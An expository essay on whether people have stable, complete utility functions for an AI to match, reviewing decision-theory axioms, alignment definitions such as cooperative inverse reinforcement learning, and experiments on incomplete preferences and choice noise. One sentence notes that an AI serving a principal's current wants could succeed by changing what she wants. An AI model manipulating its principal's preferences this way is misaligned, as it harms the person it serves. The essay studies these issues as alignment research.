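# Whether a person has a utility function for an AI to match

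## What a utility function is, and which definitions of alignment require one

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves would want. Some researchers have tried to state the problem precisely using decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences bear on choice. In that theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with larger numbers for outcomes the person prefers. This suggests defining an AI as aligned when its utility function matches that of its principal, the person it serves. We will call this the utility-equivalence definition.

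If alignment means matching the principal's utility function, she must have one. This doesn't mean she carries the numbers in her head. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with length, where numbers represent facts that are not themselves numerical. For utility, those facts are her preferences. Decision theorists have worked out exactly what preferences must be like for numbers to represent them.

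### From preferences to numbers

A person's preference relation over a set of options is defined by whether, for each pair, she finds the one at least as good as the other. She prefers tea to coffee if she finds tea at least as good as coffee but not the reverse, and she is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. Four conditions on this relation matter, and the last two concern lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

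- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Asked about tea and coffee, she may answer "tea", "coffee" or "I don't mind", but not "I can't compare them".
- Transitivity: whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Tea over coffee and coffee over milk means tea over milk.
- Continuity: if she prefers x to y and y to z, some lottery between x and z is better than y, and some other is worse. Someone who ranks ten dollars above five, and five above death, must accept a small enough risk of death for the extra five.
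- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

The textbook adds a fifth condition, that the person cares only about the overall probability of each outcome, not how many stages the lottery has. Many presentations include this condition in the definition of a lottery.

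Completeness and transitivity are enough for a weak kind of utility function, called an ordinal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, on a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function represents a person's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. One such function gives each option a number equal to how many options in the set it is at least as good as, counting itself. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, then milk gets 1, coffee 2 and tea 3. Infinite sets need a further condition. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, and "larger than" never runs in a circle, so no utility function can represent preferences that contain even one gap or cycle.

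An ordinal utility function gives only the order of a person's preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, utilities of 100, 0 and −8 represent that order as well as 3, 2 and 1. This is a problem for averaging, because the result depends on which numbers are used. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin toss between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the person's ranking of the four outcomes, but the second toss now averages 5 and looks better.

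Lotteries can measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another, which a ranking alone does not show. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, though any two numbers would do as long as Cardiff's is higher. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok gets the lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4. The two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1, and on both of them the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. That ratio is a fact about her preferences,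 and it is what "strength of preference" means here.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this procedure works. There is a function whose expected value ranks every lottery as a person does if and only if her preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions (with the one about stages taken as given). This is her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. It is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that if u represents her preferences, the functions that also represent them are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Converting between them preserves ratios of temperature differences but not ratios of temperatures, so 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, which are 68°F and 50°F.

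The difference matters for alignment when, for example, an AI books her travel. It can choose a confirmed seat to Bangkok or a standby arrangement that is equally likely to end in Cardiff or Amsterdam. Her utility function assigns ¾ to Bangkok and ½ to the standby arrangement, so she prefers Bangkok. An AI that assigns 0 to Cardiff, ¼ to Bangkok and 1 to Amsterdam ranks the cities exactly as she does, but it chooses the standby arrangement because ½ is more than ¼.

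The AI's utility function matches hers if it is a positive affine transformation of hers, or equivalently, if it ranks every lottery as she does. The numbers need not be the same, because the zero and unit of her function are arbitrary. The theorem shows that a function represents her preferences among lotteries, but the textbook lists as a separate assumption that this function is her true utility. The function measures how strong her preferences are by the risks she is willing to take.

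### Definitions that presuppose the function

An early version comes from Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*. They started from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different aims and must find incentives that bring those aims together. In their version the principal is the user of a machine, and the problem is harder because the user and the machine also perceive different things. For example, a self-driving car measures distances and speeds, while its passenger cares about arriving safely and on time. They gave a constructive proof that the conditions for trust between such a user and machine can always be created.

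Shapiro and Gervasio described the construction a year later in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*. The designer first secures "structural" alignment, which means the agent can affect the human's utility only through features that the agent's own reward also depends on. The designer then uses assessment experiments to set the agent's reward for each situation x that it perceives equal to the human's expected utility for the corresponding situation y, so that R(x) = E[U(y) | x]. The result is "functional" alignment, in which the agent always chooses the action the user prefers. Shapiro and Gervasio called this a "be all you can be" guarantee, because the designer knows before deployment that the agent will do everything it can to maximize human utility. The result is strong and covers different agents and what they can sense, but the proof assumes that the user already has a utility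 function U and that the assessment experiments yield one definite number for every situation. Shapiro and Gervasio did worry that there might be a great many situations to assess.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known version, which it offers as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". It describes a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step, so "the robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward". The reward function maps the state of the world, both players' actions and a set of parameters θ to a real number. The parameters are "static", and only the human observes them. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and learns about θ from what the human does. The robot shares the human's reward without copying her desires, so if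 it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee but not want any itself.

So the human in this game has a fixed, real-valued reward function, and she knows what it is. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how the robot's choice can depend on the size of the rewards. The human values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the robot thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, its average estimate is 0.6. The expected reward is then 54 for the paperclips, 50 for the mixture and 36 for the staples, so the robot makes paperclips. If it knew only how she would rank the three options in each case, it would have no reason to choose any of them, because she ranks staples first, then the mixture, then paperclips when θ is 0.3, and the reverse when θ is 0.9.

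Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) state the assumption most plainly in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*: "The human has a *utility function*". It covers every state of the world, and they assume it is continuous and strictly increasing in each of the L attributes the human cares about. Misalignment arises because the human can convey only some of those attributes, so the robot receives a proxy utility function that omits the rest. If people could express all their preferences to the robot, they write, "there would not be value misalignment". In their example, the designer of a content recommender cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the designer's utility is the sum of the four. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The designer's utility rises at first, then falls as the robot draws resources away from the other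 two. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human arbitrarily worse off.

The model has no lotteries, and the argument uses little more than the order in which the human ranks the states. It therefore doesn't require her preferences to have strengths, but it does require a ranking that has no gaps or cycles and doesn't change while the robot works.

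### Who still makes the assumption

These definitions are no longer current, and doubts about them are not new. The online essay *Policy Alignment* argues that an AI could learn and optimize a person's utility function and still not be perfectly aligned with that person. The argument assumes that such a function is well defined, but the essay describes this as "pretending for a moment."

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) explicitly model both a principal and an AI as maximizers of expected utility, and ask when the principal should delegate decisions to the AI. Their main theorem is, roughly, that she can rationally be willing to delegate any decision only if learning the AI's beliefs and utilities would lead her to share its preferences among actions. For particular kinds of decision, she can tolerate considerable misalignment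 if the AI knows enough more than she does or has better options.

They concede that the assumption "rarely holds in practice" but defend the model as a benchmark for rational delegation. They also argue that if alignment is hard between two transparent, rational parties, it can only be harder with opaque ones. This second argument is good when applied to the AI but weaker when applied to the principal. Her test for delegating compares the expected value of her utility function u with and without the AI, so if she has no u, she cannot compute the test at all, rather than finding it harder to pass.

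Much of everyday alignment practice assumes a utility function in a looser form. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify this assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits one to people's comparisons between a model's answers. These methods allow for some inconsistency. They usually model the probability of choosing an option c as proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Under this model, a person who answers the same question differently on two days still has one fixed U, and the difference is noise. If the noise really has this form, strengths of preference can also be inferred without lotteries, because the log-odds of choosing a over b equal β times the difference in their expected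 utilities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are "at best, *approximate*" representations of human preferences, and they would rather align AI with norms suited to its role. They allow that a single scale may work in narrow settings such as grocery shopping or travel planning, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Current practice is roughly as narrow. A rater who judges how well an answer follows instructions has not ranked all possible futures, so the utility-equivalence definition requires much more than current methods do.

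### What the definition loses when a presupposition fails

The full definition requires the principal's preferences to be complete, transitive, stable and measurable on a cardinal scale, where the size of a difference is meaningful. Neither theorem requires stability, because both describe preferences at a single moment. Stability matters when an AI has to learn the function now and act on it later.

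Cycles do the most damage. The textbook describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and prefers the mountains to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. No three numbers can represent this, so over these options the AI has nothing to match, not even an order. (A function that assigns 1 to whatever Maurice in fact does and 0 to everything else will fit any behavior, and is no use as a guide to it.)

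If a person's preferences are incomplete, an AI has something to match, but too many utility functions fit those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may have no preference between them without being indifferent. Every utility function ranks one above the other or ranks them equally, so an AI with any utility function takes a position that she has not taken.

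A person whose preferences change may have a utility function at each moment, yet there may be no answer to which one an AI should match. Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layers that interactions, including those with AI, keep reshaping, rather than as "a single static objective". An AI that serves whatever its principal currently wants could then also succeed by changing what she wants.

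When a person's preferences lack only a cardinal scale, because continuity or independence fails, the person still ranks sure outcomes and an AI can match that ranking. It can choose correctly between Cardiff and Bangkok, for example, when both are certain. But it has no utility function for evaluating the standby ticket, whose outcome is uncertain, and an AI acting in the world is seldom certain what its actions will cause.

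## Choosing the options and the evidence before testing

To test whether a real person meets the conditions of decision theory, we must first decide how finely to describe the options and what counts as a preference between them. Either decision can determine the result before the test begins.

### How much detail an option includes

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives an example in which she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although she has both at home each day. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", she seems to prefer each to the other. Indifference would explain this, but suppose she would make the same choice each day even if her flatmate had misplaced that day's drink and she had to look for it. Then she isn't indifferent, and no utility function over the two drinks fits her choices. She chooses tea on the second day because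 she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Once the options include whether she has a meeting, the conflict disappears.

On other mornings, the options would need more detail, such as whether the milk is running low. The most detailed option possible is a complete history, a record of everything that ever happens. If the options are complete histories, nobody can fail the test, because we can assign utility 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other. Whatever a person did, any other action would have led to a history with utility 0, so she maximized this function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies a version of this construction to a creature that only twitches on the ground. It discusses Shah's argument, from *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, that since every behavior maximizes some utility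 function, maximizing one doesn't show that a system pursues goals.

Such a function gives an AI nothing to match in a new situation. Suppose someone drank tea from Monday to Friday, and an AI has to make her a drink on Saturday. One function gives 1 to the history in which she has a sixth tea and 0 to every other history. Another gives 1 to the history in which she has a coffee instead. Both fit everything she has done so far, so the AI would have to know what she is going to do to know which function is hers. Even then, once events depart from the history that scores 1, every outcome scores 0. If she then faints, calling an ambulance and ignoring her score the same. The function also can't treat anything she did as a mistake. If she spilled the tea on Wednesday, the history that scores 1 includes the spill.

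A useful description of an option therefore has to be more detailed than "coffee" but much less detailed than a history. Hudík notes in *When x Becomes x'* that choice theorists have no systematic rule for deciding when an option stays the same from one set of options to another, and rely on intuition and modelling skill.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. In one of his examples, a dinner guest finds a single apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing. If the basket holds two apples, she takes one. If the options are described as "take an apple" and "take nothing", her preference between them reverses. Sen sees nothing inconsistent in her behavior, though it breaks a standard condition: whatever someone chooses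 from a larger set, she should also choose from any smaller set that still contains it.

One way to make the guest's choices fit a single ranking is to treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) instead keeps the options as they are and adds a list of which options good manners forbid in which sets. The guest's choice then only has to be the best of the permitted options. Taking an apple from a basket of two shows that she prefers an apple to nothing, but taking nothing from a basket of one doesn't show how much she likes apples, because manners permit no other choice.

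Both repairs work, but they give an AI different things to match. Suppose the guest sends a robot to the basket when one apple is left. If taking the last apple counts as a separate option, she ranks it below taking nothing, and a robot that matches her ranking leaves the apple there. In Bossert and Suzumura's model, she ranks taking the apple above taking nothing, so the robot takes the apple unless someone has also given the robot the list of norms.

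Another of Sen's examples doesn't depend on a norm. Someone would rather have tea at a distant acquaintance's house than stay at home, but she stays at home if the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns from the extra offer what kind of house it is. Her preferences can be the same in both cases: she prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. Only her beliefs about the house changed, and an AI that recorded her options as "tea" and "home" would miss this.

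### Broome's limit on redescription

These redescriptions seem reasonable, but the same method can rescue any choices whatever. The philosopher John Broome made this point with Maurice, the traveller whose preferences run in a cycle: home over Rome, Rome over the mountains, the mountains over home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Maurice can say that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is one thing, and staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains is another, because only the second is cowardly. He now has four options, which he ranks as follows:

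home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountains > home (instead of mountains)

The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, which no longer contains a cycle. But any cycle could be removed this way. If every option is labelled with its alternatives, no labelled option appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict and no set of choices can violate transitivity.

Broome offered two ways to prevent this. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows any distinction, but requires the person to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in this way. On either rule, whether Maurice's preferences form a cycle depends on whether it is rational to care about looking cowardly. So a tester must decide which preferences are rational before testing whether someone's preferences are transitive.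 Broome used this point to argue against the view that reason only requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does not think a limit is necessary. He accepts that any behavior can fit expected utility theory, because one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. That is true, but an AI serves an actual person, so it matters whether she has that goal.

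James Dreier's answer to Broome, which Mamou also discusses, is closer to what an AI would need. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that home was the alternative to the mountains. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, or had noticed and didn't mind, they are irrational. If he does care, he should be able to say that he prefers one kind of staying at home to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the other. Mamou objects that this checks only one possible explanation. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because being in Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. The distinction that matters to her is between two kinds of trip to Rome, and finding it might require asking about every option paired with every alternative.

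The objection shows that the method is laborious, but not that it has the wrong aim. An AI meant to match Maurice's preferences has to know what he cares about, whether or not caring about it is rational. Someone has to ask him, because his choices alone can't show this. He can never choose between staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains.

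### Choices, judgments and states of mind

Many economists accept revealed preference theory, on which preferring a to b just is choosing a over b, or being disposed to. Thoma defends this view of the preferences in decision theory. People choose from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or careful thought, and a theory about choices covers all of these without having to distinguish them. It even covers rats and pigeons. Thoma also doubts that people have mental states as detailed as the theory needs. When she is half awake, she makes coffee because she thinks of coffee. She has never formed an attitude to "coffee on a day with no meeting when I am not late", yet her choices may be perfectly consistent at that level of detail.

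False belief is an obvious difficulty. Someone who takes a pear because she hasn't seen the apple behind it has not shown that she prefers pears to apples. Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the theory can describe the options as the person believes them to be, while still defining preference by choice. As she saw it, the person in this example chose from a bowl of pears.

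The philosopher Daniel Hausman instead takes a preference to be a mental state, which Thoma describes as a "total comparative evaluation". On this view, someone prefers a to b if she evaluates a as better, considering everything relevant. Such a state can explain both what she chooses and what she says. It can also extend to outcomes she will never face a choice between, and a capable AI may well bring about such outcomes. Thoma replies that these evaluations explain little by themselves. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says "because I preferred it", an adult still wants to know what she likes about the card. Good explanations cite broader desires, such as wanting to complete a set or to be calm at meetings. This seems right, and it is a problem for the utility-equivalence definition, because those broader desires are what an AI could carry over to a new situation, and a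 utility function over detailed outcomes doesn't list them.

Stated judgments are a third kind of evidence. They are easy to collect and can cover any outcome that someone can describe, but a person may give the answer she thinks is expected or make one up on the spot.

The choice of evidence matters most when people act against their own judgment. A smoker may sincerely say that it would be better to stop, and then light a cigarette. If preference is choice, she prefers smoking, and it makes no sense to say that she chose what she did not prefer. If preference is what she judges best, she prefers to stop, and the cigarette was a lapse. If preference is a mental evaluation, the answer depends on what the evaluation includes, and counting her craving may tip it toward the cigarette.

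Thoma holds that choices against preference don't support the mental reading, since a preference that someone didn't act on can't explain what she did. That is a fair reply if the aim is to explain behavior. But an AI that serves the smoker has to decide whether to buy her cigarettes, and for that purpose a preference she failed to act on may be the most important one. Okasha (2015) instead argues that the psychological reading is better for describing how people decide, but that a theory of how they ought to decide needs the behavioral one. The utility-equivalence definition is partly descriptive and partly normative, because it takes a function that is supposed to describe a person and makes it the AI's goal.

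### When the same question gets different answers

Any evidence a tester uses will vary. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites extensive evidence that people who face the same options repeatedly often choose differently, and can do so within minutes. Variation that doesn't reflect a lasting preference is called choice noise.

Because of choice noise, a single violation proves little. Suppose someone ranks a above b and b above c, but when choosing between any two options, she picks the one she ranks lower one time in five. If she is asked about each pair once, her answers will form a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, even though her preferences have no cycle. If she is asked about one pair twice, she will contradict herself 32% of the time. Telling a real cycle from noise takes many repetitions and a statistical test.

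Testing for a utility function also requires an assumption about what causes the noise in a person's choices. Economists usually add a random term to a person's utility for each option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this term can stand for errors in perceiving the options or for tastes that fluctuate, and in data from many people it can also stand for differences between them. Reward learning usually assumes that the noise is error. Suppose someone picks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%. If she always prefers tea and sometimes errs, an AI that makes tea every day serves her better than her own choices do, but if her taste varies, the same AI gives her the wrong drink on three mornings in ten.

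Even the option a person chooses more often may not be the one she prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that preferences can't be inferred from choices without assuming something about the noise. Suppose x's utility for her is on average 1 lower than y's, and noise raises x's utility relative to y's by 2 three-quarters of the time and lowers it by 6 the rest of the time. The noise averages zero, but x comes out ahead by 1 three-quarters of the time and behind by 7 otherwise, so she picks x 75% of the time although y is better for her on average. Assumptions about noise can also determine the result of a test of decision theory. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman in which alternatives to expected utility fit the data better if the noise was equally large in every choice, but expected utility did as well as any of them if the size could vary.

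Their own solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people generally choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. In the example, her rare choices of y would be very quick. Suppose we count only the choices she made within some time limit. If she chose x at least as often as y for every such limit, then x's average utility is at least as high as y's, whatever the shape of the noise. The method assumes that there is an average utility to recover. It applies equally to errors and to changing tastes, so an AI can't use it to tell them apart.

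### Whether the function is in the person or the model

Whoever builds the model makes all these decisions, and some alignment researchers conclude from this that a person has no unique utility function. They argue that a person is a collection of atoms with no built-in utility function, and that people ascribe preferences to one another because it is a convenient way to predict and understand behavior. Because there are several ways to ascribe preferences, they think an AI designed to learn *the* person's utility function has the wrong target.

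The argument shows that a utility function is part of a description, but some descriptions are better than others. Thoma quotes the economist Ian Little, who compared an account of someone's behavior to a map: "The terrain of England really is explained by a map of England". A mapmaker chooses the scale and what to leave out, but not where London is. A modeler who has fixed the options in advance can check a proposed utility function against choices that weren't used to build it. The function that gives 1 to whatever happens fails this check because it makes no prediction before the choice is made.

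More than one function can pass the check. A model in which the smoker prefers smoking can predict exactly the same smoking as a model in which she prefers to stop but often lapses, and there are proofs that behavior alone isn't enough to choose between such models.

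## Testing whether a person can compare every pair of options

Completeness rules out the answer "I can't compare them". Most experiments on choice don't allow that answer either, because participants have to pick something. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains why forced choices hide missing preferences. Suppose someone can't compare x and y but has to choose, and takes x. A person who prefers x would have done the same, and a person who is indifferent might have. An AI that treats every choice as a preference would record a preference for x in all three cases.

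Outside the laboratory, people can often choose nothing. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookstore, had trouble choosing and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either one if it had been the only one in stock. If he had been indifferent, he could have taken either, so it seems he wasn't. Philosophers have a more careful test for telling indifference from a missing preference.

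### The small-improvement test

Suppose a woman is choosing between careers in teaching and carpentry, and after thinking it over she has no preference.

1. Add £500 a year to the teaching salary. She prefers teaching with the raise to teaching without it.
2. If she was indifferent between the original careers, they had equal utility for her. Teaching with the raise then has more utility than carpentry, and she should now prefer it.
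3. Ask her again. If she still has no preference between teaching with the raise and carpentry, she wasn't indifferent to begin with.

The second step assumes that if she prefers one option to a second, she also prefers it to any option she finds as good as the second. That isn't always true. Someone who can't taste a single grain of sugar may be indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next in a long series, each with one more grain, yet prefer the last cup to the first. The raise therefore has to be large enough for her to notice and want it. A critic can still say that she notices a £500 raise when the jobs are otherwise identical and overlooks it when everything else differs, but this becomes less plausible as the raise gets bigger.

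If she wasn't indifferent, there are at least four accounts of her attitude. The simplest is incomparability, which means that she has no preference between the two careers and nothing more is true of how she ranks them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation she calls parity. Her argument starts with Mozart, who was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, could run from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics answer that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads to a false conclusion. Chang's claim concerns value, but a person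 could have the corresponding attitude toward two careers, neither preferring one nor being indifferent between them. That person's preferences would still be incomplete, since completeness requires preference or indifference between every pair of options.

John Broome thinks these cases are vague, in the way that it can be vague whether a man is bald. A series of carpentry jobs might run from clearly worse than teaching to clearly better. Some jobs in between are neither clearly worse nor clearly better, and the edges of this zone are surely blurred. At the upper edge, it would be false that teaching is better, but neither true nor false that carpentry is better. Broome argues that this difference would be enough to make carpentry better, which contradicts the claim that it is unsettled whether carpentry is better. He concludes that a zone of definite incomparability can't have blurred edges,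 so the whole zone must be vague.

The remaining explanation is that she has a preference but doesn't know what it is. Similarly, someone who lifts two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a sock to one, though each has a definite weight.

The test gives the same result on all of these accounts, but they have different implications for the utility-equivalence definition. If the woman does not know her preference, she may have a utility function that an AI could help her discover. If her preference is vague, several utility functions fit her equally well, and there is no fact about which one is correct. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, any single utility function misdescribes her.

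### Paying to postpone

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) used a payment as the small improvement. Participants came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. At the first session they could commit to a sure sum or to a lottery with two equally likely prizes, or they could wait and choose between them at the second session. Committing earned a small bonus, so someone who prefers one option should commit to it, and someone who is indifferent should commit to either. Participants gave up the bonus often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to call their preferences "significantly incomplete". Danan adds that the amount of indecision was about the same for safer and riskier lotteries.

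The inference depends on Danan's stated assumption that a person is indecisive if and only if she strictly prefers to postpone. But a person who knows what she wants today might also prefer to postpone, because she expects to want something else next week or to have learned more by then. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) raise this objection to all experiments that use delay in *Difficult Decisions*.

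Costa-Gomes and colleagues shortened the delay to a single session and used real goods. They showed students all 26 sets of two or more headsets that can be formed from five models. Some students had to choose from every set. Others could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in another if that set later determined their prize. Of the 154 students who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and those students deferred on nearly half of the sets.

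Among students who could defer, 71% made choices that never contradicted one another, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The gap could arise because people contradict themselves when forced to choose between options they can't compare, or because students who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share who would have been consistent by choosing at random, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. Better evidence for the first explanation comes from a personality questionnaire. Among the most indecisive third of students, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer, while for the most decisive third the option to defer made almost no difference.

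People also defer for reasons unrelated to comparison. The first experiment included sets with only one headset, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 students who paid to defer even then, though the main results were stronger with those students included. Students in that experiment could try the headsets on before the final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. Deferring gave students no new information in the second experiment, and they deferred about as often.

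### Choosing to randomize

Someone who can't compare two options might want to let a coin decide. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered bets on two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if a ball of their chosen color was drawn. They knew the mix in urn A, which went from all red to all black in 21 steps, but not the mix in urn B. At each step they could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them. Someone who treats urn B as equivalent to one definite chance of winning, say 45%, can be indifferent between the urns at no more than one step. At every other step, urn A offers a better or worse chance than that, so they should prefer one of the urns. About half of the participants chose the device more than once. Hardly anyone did when the alternative to urn A was a sure payment, so insensitivity to small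 differences doesn't explain the result.

The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), draws the weaker conclusion that the pattern contradicts completeness only in combination with a restricted form of independence. Someone with complete preferences who dislikes unknown probabilities might value the randomizing device because it hedges between the urns. A follow-up experiment therefore charged a small amount for randomizing. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of those who had randomized repeatedly would never pay, and about a third always would. People who value hedging should be willing to pay for it, so those who never paid, about a quarter of all participants, are more likely to have incomplete preferences.

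Halevy and colleagues used bets on which of two shapes is larger to try to rule out complete preferences more thoroughly. For each bet, participants stated the known chance of winning that they considered equally valuable, and they could answer with a range. A person with definite probabilities gives one number per shape, and the two numbers add up to 100%. Someone who gives 45–55% for both shapes and splits evenly between the bets doesn't fit even very general models of complete preferences. Many choices fit definite probabilities. Those that didn't were often incompatible with the general models too, though many participants gave such answers only some of the time.

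In both experiments, everyone wanted the money and was unsure only about how to get it. The gaps were in their beliefs, so they don't show that anyone's utility function was incomplete. An AI that could measure the shapes could bet on the larger one.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, used lotteries with known probabilities, so participants' doubts would mainly be about their own tastes. The experiment, preregistered in June 2025, recruited 900 people and dropped 224, mostly for failing comprehension questions. Participants first mixed two lotteries in any proportion, then chose between their own mixture and one of the original lotteries, and could mix again. Suppose someone chooses a mixture of 70% lottery A and 30% lottery B. If she likes the mixture for itself, she should later choose it over A. If she prefers A but her choices are noisy, she should favor A over the mixture, which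 is partly B. If she doesn't know what she prefers, she should opt out in both parts and receive an undisclosed mixture.

Across three versions of the task, 76–78% of true mixtures fit noisy choice and 11–24% fit a taste for mixtures. Participants opted out of only 9–13% of the initial questions. In the main version, participants who opted out of a question also opted out of its follow-up only 24% of the time, though this was well above the 6% for those who had answered. Adeney concludes that uncertain preferences explain little of the mixing.

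This is good evidence that randomizing usually doesn't indicate a missing preference, but weaker evidence that missing preferences are rare. Random answers would have fit the noise pattern 60–69% of the time, so a person with no preference who set the slider at random would usually count as noisy. Adeney also treats the opt-out rate as a lower bound on missing preferences, because people tend to prefer answering to skipping and may dislike an undisclosed lottery.

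### Letting people say that they don't know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, such as one paying $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences and paid her according to what the estimate implied for gambles she hadn't compared. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so she had a reason to give one when a ranking would have misrepresented her preferences.

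Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but such answers made up only about 3% of comparisons. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know, so people seemed to understand the difference between not knowing and being indifferent. The share who answered "don't know" at least once was almost the same, 37%, when the probabilities were stated. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from unsettled attitudes to risk, which do affect the utility function. Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee honest answers, and that someone who would rather randomize has no way to make the estimate reflect this.

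The same participants also compared every pair without the "don't know" and "same" options, and they reversed 14% of their earlier strict preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of, which would mean that 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. The 98% is much less well supported than the 39%, because random errors in choosing could produce the same figures. An error rate of one in thirteen would lead to reversals on about 14% of questions, and over nearly fifty questions almost everyone would reverse at least once. Errors would also cluster on hard questions, which could explain why the reversals clustered where other people said "don't know".

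### Whether indifference explains the changes

A person who changes answers might also be indifferent between the options. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. Participants chose from 15 sets of two to four lotteries, saw each set five times, and could avoid choosing, at a small expected cost. Dohmen and Gerasimou then looked for a ranking, with ties allowed, that fit all 75 of a participant's decisions.

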